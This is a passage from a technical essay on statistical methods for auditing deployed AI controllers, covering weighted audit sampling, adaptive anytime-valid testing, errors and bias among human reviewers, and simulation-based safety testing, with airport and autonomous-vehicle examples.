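Suppose there are ten failures in 100,000 operations, all among the 1,000 that were flagged. The airport audits 80% of the flagged operations and 0.2% of the others, about 1,000 in total, and finds eight failures. The raw failure rate among audited operations is 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. With weights, each failure counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 failures, which gives the correct total of ten. This works only if every operation has some chance of an audit, because failures among operations that cannot be selected have no valid weight and are missing from the total.

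Small chances of selection can also make the estimate unstable. Each unflagged operation has a 0.002 chance of being audited, so if one of the 198 audits of these operations finds a failure, it counts as 1/0.002 = 500 failures, and the estimated total jumps from 10 to 510. The method is still right on average.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with corrected guesses, and choose labels where the model is uncertain. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show when their approach goes wrong. The variance of the estimate includes the average, over all cases, of

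(true value − guess)² × (1 / probability of selection − 1)

Targeted sampling gives a very imprecise estimate if the model's guesses are badly wrong in cases that the sampling rule almost never selects. A confidently wrong model creates this combination. In a survey of voters' approval of a presidential candidate, a poorly trained model made targeted sampling less precise than uniform random sampling.

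Their remedy is to mix the two:

probability of selection = (1 − m) × targeted probability + m × uniform probability

They choose m to keep the variance low even if the model's error estimates are wrong by a limited amount. In the voter survey, the mixture was more precise than either method alone. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same sensitivity to wrong error estimates by learning a smoother rule for converting uncertainty into a chance of selection.

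If the airport uses half of its 1,000 audits on a uniform sample, it finds about five of the ten flagged failures instead of eight. But each failure it finds among the unflagged operations then counts as 200 failures instead of 500, and the chance of discovering a new kind of failure more than doubles. This is probably worthwhile for drift detection, because the flags reflect what used to be dangerous.

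### Labels on demand

An operator can also use fewer labels by requesting them when an unlabelled signal changes. An input monitor can detect new paint in the camera images but can't distinguish a repainted hangar from a misleading line, whereas a person with a surveying instrument can. Suppose large position errors used to occur in 10% of operations. If the network follows the new line every time, two measurements are enough for a strong suspicion, because two large errors in a row would happen only 1% of the time at the old rate. If the error rate has risen to 30%, equally strong evidence would typically require about 30 measurements.

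Investigators seldom fix such a sample in advance. They look at a few cases, follow a hunch, and stop when they are satisfied, which invalidates an ordinary statistical test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that permits all of this. It works as a series of bets:

1. The auditor picks any group of cases that seems suspicious, provided that it isn't too small a share of the whole.
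2. The auditor draws a case at random from that group and gets its label.
3. The evidence grows if the system failed and shrinks if it succeeded.
4. The auditor can then switch to another group, continue or stop.

Suppose the system should be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group, and the auditor bets that it is right only 60% of the time in the group they chose. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches about 28 after three failures and two successes. If the system met its target in every group, the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, whichever groups the auditor chose. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 labels in their experiments.

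A result of this kind proves that a weak spot exists, but it can't give the average failure rate, because the auditor chose cases that seemed likely to fail. Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. A pass certifies the system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any weak spot, which is hard to establish when the strategy is a hunch.

Labels requested only when a monitor signals a problem miss any drift that the monitor can't detect. If P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same, nothing prompts anyone to ask for labels. The airport would therefore also need audits on a fixed schedule, even when no monitor has signaled a problem.

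### When the labels are wrong

These calculations all assume that the labels are correct. That may be reasonable when the labels come from a surveying instrument, but many audits depend on human judgment, and human errors matter more when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly report a failure in one of every 1,000 good operations, a random audit of 10,000 operations with one real failure will show about 11. Among flagged operations, where the true failure rate is 1%, the same reviewers would report about 1.1%, so false reports do much less harm when audits target flagged operations.

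Adding more reviewers may not correct errors in the labels. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that work with rare events systematically distorts people's judgment. Reviewers who see the same long run of ordinary cases can develop the same bias, and averaging their answers does not remove it.

A system can also influence the reviewers who check it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each of two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI program's findings on chest X-rays. Each reader judged 18 images in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site and rose at the other, although the programs did not change. Luis and colleagues suggest that readers at the second site were growing too trusting. With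 so few readers this is weak evidence, but the precaution is easy. If reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output, their labels can't drift towards it.

### Replaying interventions

Auditing cannot show what would have happened without an intervention, but a simulator can estimate it. Engineers load the aircraft's recorded position, speed and surroundings from just before the pilot took over or the emergency brakes engaged, then run the simulated controller without the intervention to see whether the aircraft leaves the runway.

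In the earlier example, the record could show only that there would have been between 1 and 100 excursions per million operations without emergency braking. If 30 of the 99 emergency stops end in an excursion when replayed without it, the estimate is 31, including the one that really happened. An increase to 60 the following year would be a warning to the airport that the controller was becoming more dangerous, even if the brakes still prevented nearly every accident.

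The replayed outcome is an estimate, so it needs to be corrected using real outcomes. Engineers can replay operations that nobody interrupted and compare the simulated endings with the real ones. These are mostly mild cases, so the correction would not reveal errors that occur only in severe ones. For example, a simulator that is accurate for gentle steering might be wrong about tyres sliding on a wet surface.

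*PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision rules, notes that standard prediction-powered inference starts from real cases and predicts only their outcomes. Fully simulated operations are further from that setting because a model generates both the case and its outcome, so the method needs a different correction.

### Testing the current controller in simulation

Simulation is especially attractive for a controller that keeps learning, because engineers can test each version before it has any service record. With a fast enough simulator, they could run every version through the 12 million operations needed to detect a doubled excursion risk.

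It can also make dangerous situations more common than they are in reality. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated city traffic from recordings of human drivers, then made the surrounding vehicles perform risky manoeuvres more often. The weights described above correct for this. If a car cuts in 100 times as often as it would in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash.

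They used the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also exposed faults that nobody had listed beforehand, including a failure to get through certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. A crash rate this high is easy to measure, but measuring one as low as that of human drivers would take far more simulated driving, and small inaccuracies in the simulated traffic could then dominate the result.

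The weights remove the bias caused by making danger more frequent, but they can't remove errors in the simulator itself. A simulator represents the process as it was when engineers built or last updated the simulator. If the real emergency brakes wear out, the simulated ones still work, so every version of the controller could pass its tests while the real excursion risk rose. Similarly, if human drivers learn that automated cars always yield and begin to cut in more sharply, simulated drivers based on old recordings will keep driving as before.

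Simulation can therefore reveal a change in the controller but not in the world around it. To detect the latter, the airport has to compare the simulator with new measurements. If real aircraft now need more distance to stop than the simulator predicts, engineers need to update the simulated brakes before they trust another test. Liu, Yan and colleagues also drove real cars on a closed track, where worn brakes would affect the result. The other road users on a track still follow a script, so detecting changes in real traffic would require recordings from real roads.
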